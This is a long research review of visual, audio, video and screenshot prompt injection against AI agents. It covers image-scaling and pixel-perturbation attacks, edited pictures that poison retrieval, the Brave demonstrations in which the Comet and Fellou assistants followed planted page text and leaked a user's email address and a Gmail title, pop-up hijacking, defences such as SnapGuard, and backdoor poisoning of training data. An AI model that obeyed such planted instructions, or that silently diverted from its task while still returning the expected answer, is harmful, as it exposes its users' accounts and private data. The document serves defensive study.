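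One experiment used 300 pictures with hidden text, each 512 by 512 pixels. Four models were asked to describe each picture and report any text. An attack counted as successful only if the model reported the hidden text after the picture was shrunk but not at full size. A separate model compared the answers with the hidden text. When the pictures were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the success rate ranged from 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

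| Size after shrinking | Original pixels for each remaining pixel | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 16 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 5.2 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 2.3 | 5.60% |

Reducing a picture to 64 by 64 pixels is extreme, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a stress test rather than a description of normal products. But they also selected their training pictures for success at that size, so the table shows the limits of these particular pictures. Pictures designed for 224 by 224 might do better. The results don't contradict those of Trail of Bits, whose pictures targeted each product's exact scaling method.

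*Chameleon* (2025) claims that another scaling attack succeeds 87% to 91% of the time with imperceptible changes. Those rates would be comparable with the ones in the table only if the models, picture sizes and definitions of success were the same.

Zhao and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so they make no claim about what people can see. Some viewers might find the letters by squinting or stepping back, which blurs fine detail much as shrinking the image does. Artists and psychologists have used this effect to make *hybrid images*, which look different from near and far.

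Reading the text rarely led to harmful actions. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages and sent agents to them, the Gemini agent noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% in the baseline condition. It took a relevant harmful action in 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% at baseline. GPT-4o did so in 3.67%, compared with 1.67%. With 300 cases in each condition, the differences in harmful actions amount to five or six cases, which could be due to chance.

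Ordinary image processing did not stop the attack. In a separate test on 100 pictures, it succeeded in 68% of cases with no defence and in 69% after JPEG compression and area scaling. Blurring and several other treatments also made almost no difference. Letters made of large light and dark areas survive these treatments, just as a sign stays readable in a compressed photograph.

The proposed defence, ScaleGuard, compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. It rejects a picture if text that is absent at full size appears consistently in the smaller versions. On 70 new attack pictures, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker had one round to adapt to it, the rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0% on another 40 pictures.

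ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test, but with so few pictures, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. It also has to examine ten versions of each picture. Developers who know exactly how their product shrinks pictures could use less computation by comparing the original with only the version their model will receive.

### Changes too small to notice

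The third case contains no text at any size. A picture is a grid of numbers to a model, and many slight changes to those numbers can add up to a different answer. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* describes the aim as making the attacker's chosen output as likely as possible. With the usual limit on the size of the changes, the problem is

maximise p(ŷ | x′, q) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

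where x is the original picture, x′ is the changed one, q is the user's question and ŷ is the answer that the attacker wants. The expression p(ŷ | x′, q) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The limit means that no colour value may change by more than ε. If ε is 8, for example, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

An attacker with access to the model's parameters can calculate how changing each value would affect the probability. A program then adjusts all the values slightly in the useful direction, keeps them within the limit, and repeats the process. Tools that subtly alter images to protect artists' work rely on a similar calculation.

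The numerical limit ε is only a rough substitute for a test with people. The same change may be invisible in leaves but noticeable in a clear sky, and it can be easier to see on a good screen. Calling a change imperceptible because it stays below ε is therefore an assumption.

Researchers at Florida International University altered pictures so that BLIP-2, an older open model, would answer requests it normally refuses, and the number of harmful responses nearly doubled (Florida International University, 2026). Anyone can download BLIP-2 and inspect its parameters, which makes it much easier to calculate such alterations. The result doesn't show whether the same pictures would affect a current commercial model.

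An attacker without access to the target model can prepare a picture on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work on current vision-language models in which such pictures had limited success on models that the attacker could not inspect. Zhao and colleagues' pictures were more successful. The team used an open Qwen model to choose its training pictures, and the attack also worked on models from three other companies. The likely reason is that many models learn to recognise letters, while a pattern of small changes may exploit a peculiarity of one model.

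Resizing can also weaken small changes. Suppose each pixel in a block of 16 changes by 8 levels, up or down at random. If resizing averages the block into one pixel, the typical change is 8/√16, or 2 levels. JPEG compression discards some fine detail too. But the changes in an attack are not random, and an attacker who knows how a product processes pictures can account for those steps when calculating the changes. Some older defences resize each picture by a random amount, so the attacker cannot predict the exact result.

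The JPEG results from Zhao and colleagues don't show whether small pixel changes survive compression, because their pictures contained large letter shapes. A defender can test for small changes by asking the model the same question about several slightly altered copies of a picture. If the answers differ sharply, the picture is worth checking further, but an ambiguous photograph can cause the same result.

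### A picture edited to show a false fact

In the fourth case, people and models get the same false picture. This matters most in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a system searches a collection for relevant material and gives it to a model along with the user's question. If someone asks how many toes a rooster has, the system might retrieve a photograph of a rooster. An attacker who has edited the foot in that photograph can change the model's answer without adding any text.

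Liang and colleagues built such pictures automatically for *Vis-Poison*, published in August 2026. One model planned a small edit that would support a wrong answer, an image editor made the edit, and the first model checked the result. A single attempt produced a usable picture for 4,416 of 6,046 questions, or 73%. The researchers then tested 1,260 of these pictures by adding each one to a collection of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs.

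The attack has to pass two stages. The search must rank the edited picture first, and the model must then give the planned wrong answer. Roughly,

overall success = share of pictures retrieved × share of false answers after retrieval

In collections of 30,000 photographs, the search ranked the edited picture first in 57.2% to 88.0% of cases, depending on the search method and the collection. Six models given the edited picture produced the planned answer in 69.8% of cases on average. Overall success ranged from 40.16% to 65.40%.

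The search succeeded so often because the edits were small. Some systems search captions that a model writes for each picture, and a caption for the edited rooster might still describe only a rooster in a yard. Other systems compare the picture directly with the question, and a changed foot barely affects the overall match. When the user then asks about toes, the model examines the part the attacker changed.

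Colour changes were the most effective, at 86.9%, followed by replaced objects at 83.0% and altered signs at 78.6%. Changes in the number of objects worked in 58.0% of cases and changes in layout in 53.9%. Models are often poor at counting and judging positions, so they may have misread some of the number and layout changes.

Liang and colleagues first asked each question without a picture. When a model had answered correctly, the edited picture changed its answer to the planned false one in 62.4% of cases. This isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because if a user asks about a particular building and the system supplies a photograph of it, the model should normally trust the photograph over its memory.

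The experiment may overstate how easily an edited picture would be retrieved in practice. The other photographs came from COCO and Flickr30k, two general collections of everyday scenes, and may have included no close match for a question about an unusual bird. A museum's or encyclopedia's collection would probably include genuine pictures of the same bird.

The same applies to a test that gave models the top three pictures instead of one. The rate of the planned false answer fell from 70.6% to 63.1%, but the two extra pictures may not have shown the relevant fact. Two genuine pictures of the same subject could lower it much more.

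Another possible source of error is that this model, Gemma 4-31B, planned and approved the edited pictures and also judged the final answers. Using one model kept the standard consistent, but if it misread a picture, the mistake could affect both steps.

Detectors found few of the edits. TruFor, a program that looks for signs of image forgery, blocked seven of 180 pictures (3.89%). A second check had a model write a caption for each picture, searched the caption for attempted manipulation and compared its claims with information on the web. This blocked 41 pictures (22.78%). The caption check can only test facts that appear in the caption, so it can't verify the number of toes if the caption leaves it out.

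A better check would run after someone asks a question. The system could answer from the retrieved picture, then look for other pictures or text that support the answer. This would take more computation and would fail if the attacker had planted several matching pictures, but it would at least examine the detail the answer depends on.

A person who doesn't know the subject may do no better than the detectors. A gardener might see that the cuts in the nursery's edited photograph are in the wrong place, but a beginner would have no reason to doubt them. Liang and colleagues measured success on models, so their rates don't show how often people would be deceived.

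### Text stored with a picture

An image file can also contain *metadata*, such as the date, the camera model, the location and a written description. Metadata isn't part of the visible picture, so neither a person looking at the picture nor OCR finds it. A model receives it only if the program that opens the file passes it on.

RAG systems may also store captions and summaries with their pictures. Liang and colleagues describe several earlier attacks that relied on false text of this kind, including MM-MEPA, which altered metadata. Such attacks are less useful when the system gives the model only the picture, and they are easier to detect. The caption check blocked every example of PoisonedEye, an attack that stores instructions with a picture.

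A defender can list the metadata fields and check them for commands, as with response headers. Removing all the fields is simpler, but it also removes legitimate information about a picture's author and origin.

### Sound

A microphone turns sound into a series of numbers, a codec compresses them, and other software may reduce the number of samples per second before a model processes the recording. Each step can add or remove something, so the model may not receive what a listener heard.

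Aliasing affects sound as well as pictures. Speech software often uses 16,000 samples per second, which can represent tones up to 8,000 hertz. A recording with 48,000 samples per second can also contain a tone of 23,000 hertz, which is above the range of human hearing. If a program keeps every third sample without removing high tones first, that tone becomes

23,000 − 16,000 = 7,000 hertz

which most people can hear. Well-designed software filters out the high tones before it reduces the rate.

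A microphone can cause a similar change. Strong ultrasound may distort the microphone's response and create lower tones in the recording that nobody in the room heard. A defender who plays back the recording may hear those tones, so it helps to keep the signal the model received.

A louder sound can also *mask* speech, preventing people from noticing it. Music or traffic noise might mask a quiet command. Codecs such as MP3 use the same effect to save space, storing less detail where people are unlikely to hear it. Compression may therefore damage a masked command, but it won't always remove it.

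The method for making small pixel changes also works for sound, but it limits the change to each audio sample instead of each colour value. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on using images and sounds to inject instructions into models.

If a system turns speech into text and gives the model only the transcript, a defender can search the transcript like any other text. An audio-language model, which processes sound directly, may not produce a transcript. A defender can make one with another program, but that program might miss words that the model recognised, just as OCR can miss tilted text in a picture.

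Researchers who studied image scaling have named sound as a likely next target. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, lists audio transformations among the processing steps that could carry instructions, and Trail of Bits calls for work on voice AI. Both give reasons to test audio-language models, but neither source measures how often such an attack would succeed.

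A frequency or volume limit cannot prove that people will miss a command, because what they hear also depends on their age, the loudspeaker, the room and the background noise. A convincing test would play the recording to listeners under realistic conditions, first without telling them that it contains speech and then after asking them to listen for it.

### Video

A video combines pictures and sound, so all of these cases can occur in it. Many systems also give a model only some of the frames, which adds another sampling step.

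Suppose a video has 30 frames per second and a system keeps one of them each second. Text that appears in a single frame is on screen for about 33 milliseconds. A viewer may see only a flicker, but if the system keeps that frame, the model receives it as a still picture and can read the text as easily as in any other image. For a frame chosen at random, the chance of this is one in 30. A viewer can also see text that the model never receives, such as a warning that is on screen for half a second but falls between two of the frames the system keeps.

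Watching a video at normal speed is a poor check for hidden content. A defender needs to save the frames the AI system selected and run OCR on them after any resizing. Subtitle tracks need a separate check, because a player may hide them by default while other software extracts their text.

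## What changes when an AI agent reads the web through screenshots?

An agent that works from screenshots receives a web page as a picture, much as a visitor sees it. Most hidden text doesn't reach the agent, because the browser doesn't draw it. But a screenshot includes advertisements, pop-ups and the words inside photographs, and the agent can respond to them by clicking and typing.

### How does a screenshot agent work?

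Suppose the plant nursery also sells trees online, and a customer tells an agent to order an apple tree. The agent repeats these steps until it has placed the order:

1. The browser renders the page, including its pictures and any pop-ups.
2. The agent's software captures the visible part as a grid of pixels. It may also shrink the picture, which exposes the agent to the image-scaling attacks described earlier.
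3. A vision-language model interprets the picture, along with the customer's request and a record of the agent's earlier steps.
4. The model chooses an action, such as clicking the button that adds the tree to the basket or typing a postcode.
5. The software carries out the action, and the changed page becomes the next screenshot.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write one round of this loop as

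aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)

where xₜ is the current screenshot, hₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, p is the instructions from the developer and the user, π is the model and aₜ is the action it chooses. As with text, the model has no reliable way to separate the page from the customer's request, as *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) points out. Because the history includes earlier screenshots, a planted instruction can also affect the agent after it has left the page.

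Agents differ in how they choose what to click. A *computer-use agent* receives only the screenshot and gives the coordinates of its next click. A *browser-use agent* also receives a list of the page's links, buttons and fields, and chooses from that list. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent that views pages and acts through clicks and keystrokes, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025).

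### What does a screenshot leave out, and what does it add?

| Content | Does it appear in the screenshot? |
|---|---|
| Response headers, metadata, alt text and code comments | No |
| Elements that a style rule has switched off | No |
| The address behind a button or link | No, unless the page also displays it |
| Text in exactly the background colour | No |
| Text further down the page | Only after the agent scrolls to it |
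| Faint text | Yes, if its colour differs even slightly from the background |
| Photographs and the words in them | Yes |
| Advertisements and pop-ups | Yes, and a pop-up may cover the rest of the page |

By the stricter count given earlier, screenshots would have excluded about 79% of the real instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected.

However, a screenshot gives more outsiders a way to reach the agent. The text of a web crawl rarely includes advertisements, but the browser draws them before the agent's software captures the page. Somebody who buys advertising space on the nursery's site can therefore show the agent words and pictures without access to the nursery's server.

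A screenshot also doesn't show where a button leads. A button marked "Continue" looks the same whether it opens a checkout page or downloads a harmful file. The address is in the HTML, so the code contains the evidence while the picture looks harmless, which is the reverse of the usual problem with hidden text.

### What did Brave find in Comet and Fellou?

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of the browser company Brave, published *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, which demonstrates attacks on two AI browsers, one with faint text and one with plainly visible text. For the faint-text attack, they hid an instruction in an image in light blue letters on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot of the page in Perplexity's browser, Comet, and asked about it, Comet extracted the faint text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question.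 Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR but could not confirm it, because the browser's code isn't public.

In the published example, the user asked who the author was. The assistant followed an instruction in the image to find the email address on the user's Perplexity account page and send it to another site. The user, rather than an agent working on its own, chose to take the screenshot, but the model received the faint text in the same way.

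The attack on Fellou, another AI browser, used plainly visible text on a web page. Fellou had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, but it treated visible page content as trusted. The user only had to tell the assistant to go to the page. Fellou then sent the page's visible text to its model with the request, and the assistant opened the user's Gmail account and leaked the title of a recent email. Chaikin and Sahib don't report whether Fellou got the text from a screenshot or from the page's code, but this makes no difference to the attack because both would have contained the instruction.

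Brave has a commercial interest in these findings. *Agentic Browser Security*, an earlier post by Chaikin and Sahib, announced that Brave was developing its own agent for its assistant, Leo. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* notes that Leo faces similar security problems. The demonstrations are still good evidence that the attacks were possible, but two successful examples can't show how often they would work.

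It is also unclear whether Perplexity or Fellou fixed the problem. Brave told Fellou about its flaw on 20 August and Perplexity about the screenshot flaw on 1 October, then published both on 21 October without reporting a fix. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a commentary on Brave's post, software developer Simon Willison also noted that Brave mentioned no fix. Neither company seems to have replied publicly.

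Perplexity did reply about the earlier hidden-text flaw, which Brave published in August 2025. PPC Land reported that Perplexity's head of communications said the company had worked with Brave to fix it, but The Decoder reported that Brave considered the problem not fully resolved. Perplexity had also paid for an outside test before launching Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four methods that extracted private information from a user's Gmail during that test.

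Opera's response was easier to verify. Its Neon browser had passed hidden HTML elements to its assistant, a flaw that using a screenshot would have avoided. Opera first closed the report as not applicable, then reopened it three days later. Brave states in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that it checked the fix before publishing.

### How often do planted pictures and pop-ups work?

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on 163 tasks from 137 websites. An attack succeeded if the agent's next action was a particular wrong one, such as clicking a button in an advertisement. They tested SeeAct, a research agent, with four open models. SeeAct first describes its next action in words, then uses the page's code to find the matching button. They also tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that chooses its action in a single step.

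| What the attacker added | SeeAct described the wrong action | SeeAct also picked the planned button | OpenClaw took the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written instruction | 16.0–22.7% | 3.7–16.0% | 30.7% |
| A written instruction to disregard the earlier ones | 17.2–35.6% | 4.3–27.0% | 44.2% |
| A pop-up | 15.3–29.4% | 3.7–9.8% | 25.2% |
| A specially altered picture | 95.0–98.3% | 70.2–97.2% | 98.5% |

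The altered picture measured about 300 by 300 pixels, the size of an ordinary advertisement, and contained no written instruction. Its success rates are high, but Dai and colleagues had full access to the models' parameters, which they list as a limitation, and needed about an hour of computing for each picture. The models were also small, with at most 11 billion parameters.

*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found earlier visual attacks much less effective against leading commercial models available only through an API. But its own adaptive attack produced harmful outputs from such models, and some text injections that had failed alone succeeded when a picture was added. The earlier attacks may therefore have done less well partly because they were weak, not only because the models were robust.

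Phone agents have similar problems. A different paper with the same name, *MIRAGE* (2026), planted content in screenshots from ten mobile apps, where users' posts normally appear. All five agents it tested were vulnerable to some degree. More realistic injections were no more likely to succeed, so a filter that only looks for odd or badly made content would not reliably tell injections from normal screens. The test covered one screenshot and one action at a time, so it did not measure whether an agent might correct its mistake at a later step.

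Pop-ups can succeed much more often than the 3.7% to 9.8% in the table. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary-looking notices, such as a request to sign in, placed over copies of ten real websites. Each notice's button led to a false sign-in page, a false permission page or a malicious download, and the screenshot did not show the web address. The attacker knew how the agent's defence worked and could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds.

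Agents that received only screenshots did what the attacker wanted, such as typing into the false sign-in page, in an average of 91.87% of cases across ten defences. For agents that also received a list of page elements, the average was 91.99% across eleven defences. The defences included SnapGuard. The list probably made so little difference because it included each button's label but not its address.

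The two pop-up results differ partly because Dai and colleagues used a fixed pop-up to request an action unrelated to the user's task. A sign-in notice seems to be part of the task because people often have to close or answer one before continuing. The 92% figure also applies to an attacker who has adapted to a known defence, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would fall for the pop-ups already on the web.

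Older tests used more obvious pop-ups. *VPI-Bench* (2025) used pop-ups, messages and emails that openly instructed the agent to take actions such as deleting a user's files or emailing private data. A detector that recognises such wording may do well on that test and still miss an attack worded as a polite sign-in notice. The evidence on faint text is weaker because Brave's demonstration with Comet gives no success rate.

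### How does SnapGuard check a screenshot?

SnapGuard examines each screenshot before the agent receives it. Du and colleagues designed it for agents that can't access the page's code. It combines a measurement of the whole picture with a search for suspicious words, and it doesn't need a large vision-language model.

The measurement, called the *visual stability indicator*, starts with the gradient at each pixel, which is how sharply the brightness changes there. It then calculates how much the gradients vary:

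φ(x) = mean of g² − (mean of g)²

where x is the screenshot and g is the size of the gradient at a pixel. If every pixel has the same gradient, φ is 0. If half the pixels have a gradient of 0 and the other half have 100, φ is 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500. Du and colleagues expected malicious content to make a screenshot unusually smooth. In their examples, two harmless screenshots scored 17,360 and 16,822, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard treats a low score as suspicious, with a cut-off chosen so that this measurement alone would flag about 5% of harmless pictures.

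To find faint words, SnapGuard reverses the brightness of nearly white areas. A white background changes from a brightness of 255 to 0, which is black, while slightly darker letters at 230 stay as they are, so letters that were almost invisible become easy to read. SnapGuard runs OCR on both the original and the reversed picture, then searches the combined text for requests to click, enter a password, open a link or ignore the agent's instructions.

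In one example, a screenshot seemed to show an ordinary form on a government website. OCR on the original found only the form's text, but the reversed copy revealed fragments of an instruction to abandon the user's task.

Each part of SnapGuard improved detection. The full method detected 66% of attacks, compared with 57% without the reversal and 49% without the visual indicator. When Du and colleagues replaced the list of phrases with a small language model, Llama 3 8B, detection fell to 37% and false alarms rose from 9% to 18%.

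### How accurate is it?

The test used 2,185 malicious pictures from eight attacks and 948 harmless ones in two groups, embedded images and screenshots. The table compares SnapGuard with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model prompted to detect attacks.

| Attack | Malicious content | SnapGuard detected | GPT-4o detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Transparent page elements that request private data | 80% | 80% |
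| WebInject | Small pixel changes to the page | 53% | 0% |
| Pop-up | Pop-ups with instructions | 70% | 84% |
| WASP | Instructions in posts on sites such as Reddit | 71% | 92% |
| VWA-emb | Altered pictures, such as product photographs | 75% | 4% |
| VWA-shot | The same type of attack in screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| VPI-BU | Visible instructions for browser-use agents | 82% | 89% |
| VPI-CU | Visible instructions for computer-use agents | 81% | 93% |

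SnapGuard had a higher F1 score than GPT-4o (0.75 compared with 0.71) because it found many of the altered pictures that GPT-4o missed. GPT-4o was at least as good at finding the other five attacks, and its false alarm rate rounded to zero. SnapGuard wrongly flagged 4% of harmless embedded images and 14% of harmless screenshots.

The published F1 scores match what these rates would give if half the pictures were malicious. On the web, where injections are rare, false alarms matter much more. At a 14% false alarm rate, an agent that needs 20 screenshots to order a tree would get 2.8 false alarms on average, so it would rarely finish an order if it stopped at every alarm.

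SnapGuard's clearest advantage is speed. It took 1.81 seconds per screenshot, nearly all of it for OCR, compared with 14.50 seconds for GPT-4o. Du and colleagues also ran existing text-based detectors on OCR output. The best of these, PromptArmor, detected 29% of the attacks, and the OCR model used for this test took more than a minute per screenshot.

### What would SnapGuard miss?

SnapGuard did worst on altered pictures within screenshots, detecting only 13% of them. Small pixel changes leave no words for OCR to find, and the visual indicator measures the entire screenshot, so a change in one small area may hardly affect the score. The altered advertisements from Dai and colleagues would probably be hard to detect too, since they cover about a tenth of the picture and contain no written instruction.

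The indicator may also flag harmless pages because they are simple. A search page with a single box has few edges and little texture, so it could get a low score. This might explain some of the false alarms, though Du and colleagues don't break them down by type of page.

The brightness reversal is designed for pale text on nearly white backgrounds. It might not help with Brave's blue letters on yellow, but ordinary OCR might read those anyway, as Comet's text recognition apparently did.

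SnapGuard can't check where a button leads, because it receives only the screenshot. A sign-in notice from an attacker may contain exactly the same words as a real one, so stricter text matching would block real sign-in pages too. A browser could instead look up the button's address in the HTML just before the click and compare it with the site the user meant to visit.

### Would a person watching the agent notice?

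People can often follow what an agent does. Comet shows the assistant's reasoning and a record of its clicks in a side panel, according to *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, a summary from ICAI, an Indian accountancy body. In Brave's demonstration, Fellou's sidebar also displayed messages listing its steps, first that the page's instructions required it to open Gmail, and then that it was opening Gmail. A user who read those messages immediately could have tried to stop it, but one who wasn't watching would have found out too late, if at all.

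No published study seems to have tested whether people supervising a live agent notice a hijacking in time. In one of the closest experiments, Dai and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of still screenshots, one with the team's altered picture and one with another attack, and asked which looked malicious. Participants chose the altered picture in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the sum of the individual results, though the paper's text gives a total of eight. They never compared it with an untouched page, so the result shows that the altered picture looked less suspicious than the other attacks, but not that people would overlook it.

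The same participants were good at recognising pop-ups, choosing them as the malicious picture in 52 of 60 comparisons. People who aren't looking for an attack may react very differently. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers secretly added pop-ups, protection plans and special offers to shopping sites. When asked afterwards, 25 of the 29 participants said they had believed the additions came from the websites. Those participants were shopping for themselves, and somebody supervising an agent might pay even less attention to the page.

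The time a user has to intervene also depends on the attack. A malicious download needs only one click, so the user would have to recognise the danger before the agent clicks. A fake sign-in page gives the user a little longer, because the agent must open it and then type something.

A normal result does not prove that the agent behaved properly. *WebTrap* (2026) describes attacks that divert an agent partway through a task and then let it return to the user's request. The security company Zenity demonstrated a similar attack on Perplexity's Comet, using a calendar invitation instead of a screenshot. Comet sent the contents of local files to an attacker while still giving the user the expected answer, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026). Perplexity fixed the flaw before Zenity published it.

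If an agent needed the user's approval before each sensitive action, the user wouldn't have to watch it constantly. The approval request would need to show where a button leads and what data the agent is about to send, because a picture of a "Continue" button alone gives the user no more information than the agent had. Chaikin and Sahib also recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that a hijacked assistant can't use the accounts a person is signed in to.

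## Does planted text survive the making of training datasets?

Hidden text that doesn't appear in a screenshot can still reach a model through its training data, because most training text comes from the code of web pages. The hidden text must first survive crawling, text extraction and curation filters.

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how much gets through. It multiplies three probabilities:

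P(included) = P(page accepts planted text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(page passes the filters)

The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that got through the step before.

### How many planted comments would get through?

Graf and colleagues applied HALFLIFE to comments like the one a stranger might leave under the plant nursery's pruning advice. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced comments in archived pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the published tools behind Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still held one passed the filters:

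0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The table follows a million crawled pages through the same steps.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

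The paper's introduction gives the result as 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference. It matters little, because other uncertainties are much larger.

The planted comments hardly affected a page's chances. Pages passed the filters in 7.2% of cases with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. This would be expected from filters that judge whole pages. In a further test, GPT-4.1 revised comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the quality classifier's score was about 300 times the threshold for that topic.

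Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of a finished dataset. Since the filters discard most crawled pages, the planted comments would make up more than 0.13% of what remains. But the 0.13% assumes that the attacker comments on every page with a comment section, which would take about 73 million comments in a crawl the size of August 2026's. A planted comment may also be one short paragraph on a long page, so its share of the text is much smaller than its share of the documents.

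The 3.4% is probably too high an estimate of where a stranger could post. In a separate, larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software (23%) let people comment without an account. If an attacker could post only on pages like these, the overall result would fall to about 0.03%. An attacker can create accounts, but many sites also have moderators, spam filters or old discussions that no longer accept replies.

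Graf and colleagues never posted on a real website, where they might have harmed its users, so their experiment didn't face these obstacles. They did check on private copies of WordPress, with default settings, that automatically posted comments show up in the extracted text. Because the experiment left out the obstacles, the 0.13% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a real attack, and it applies to only one pipeline.

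The English filter removes more than half of the pages that reach it, but it offers no general protection because a developer who wants text in another language would keep those pages. Graf and colleagues suspect that languages with few web pages are at greater risk, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of their text.

### Why advertisements fail on this route

An attacker who can't post comments could buy advertising space instead. This works against agents that read screenshots, but HALFLIFE estimates that ads have practically no chance of entering a text dataset.

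Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising spaces on 330,567 archived pages. None contained a text advertisement, and 92.9% were empty placeholders because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript.

A crawler that runs JavaScript, which Common Crawl's does not, collects little more text from advertisers. On 10,000 pages that Graf and colleagues loaded in a browser, 75.9% of the advertising spaces held a frame from another site. A frame is a page within a page, and the browser's security rules keep its content separate from the surrounding text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but all of it was Google's automatic topic links and stray code, not text written by advertisers.

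The second probability in the formula is therefore close to zero, and buying more advertisements doesn't change that. The result applies only to advertisements that a network places automatically. Sponsored articles and banners that a site sells directly can be part of the page's own text, but the publisher has to approve them first.

### Do planted comments change a model?

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with small amounts of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Citroën over Renault. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the sentence favouring the first company. Models trained without planted text did so in 52% to 55% of cases.

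They repeated the test after *instruction tuning*, a later training stage in which a model learns from examples of helpful answers and becomes an assistant. That stage included no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added when it made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training text.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001%, before tuning | 0.1%, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
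|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the planted text had a clear effect on models of every size. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the larger dose's effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This text was styled as a chat transcript, which a filter could easily recognise. Planted text without chat labels, which looked more like an ordinary comment, affected the largest model just as strongly before tuning (+18.2), but tuning erased the effect (−0.3).

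The remaining two or three points in the largest models are hard to distinguish from noise, since the test had only 20 pairs of sentences for each pair of companies. The experiment is good evidence that planted comments can shift a raw model, but weak evidence that they shift a finished assistant. It doesn't show what would happen to commercial models, which are much larger than any of these and go through much longer tuning.

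### What the 250-document result shows

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a very small number of documents can be enough for another kind of attack, planting a *backdoor*. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. In their main experiment, the intended behaviour was to respond with gibberish.

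A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The team measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably gibberish. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

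The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but poisoning it took no more documents. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

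Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so their experiment doesn't show whether the documents would survive a crawl or a filter. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would persist through the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. More complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in certain situations, might need more documents.

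Graf and colleagues calculate that, at their estimated success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset. They consider this feasible with automated commenting. However, the poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters as much as the number of documents, which neither paper tests, 250 comments would fall far short.

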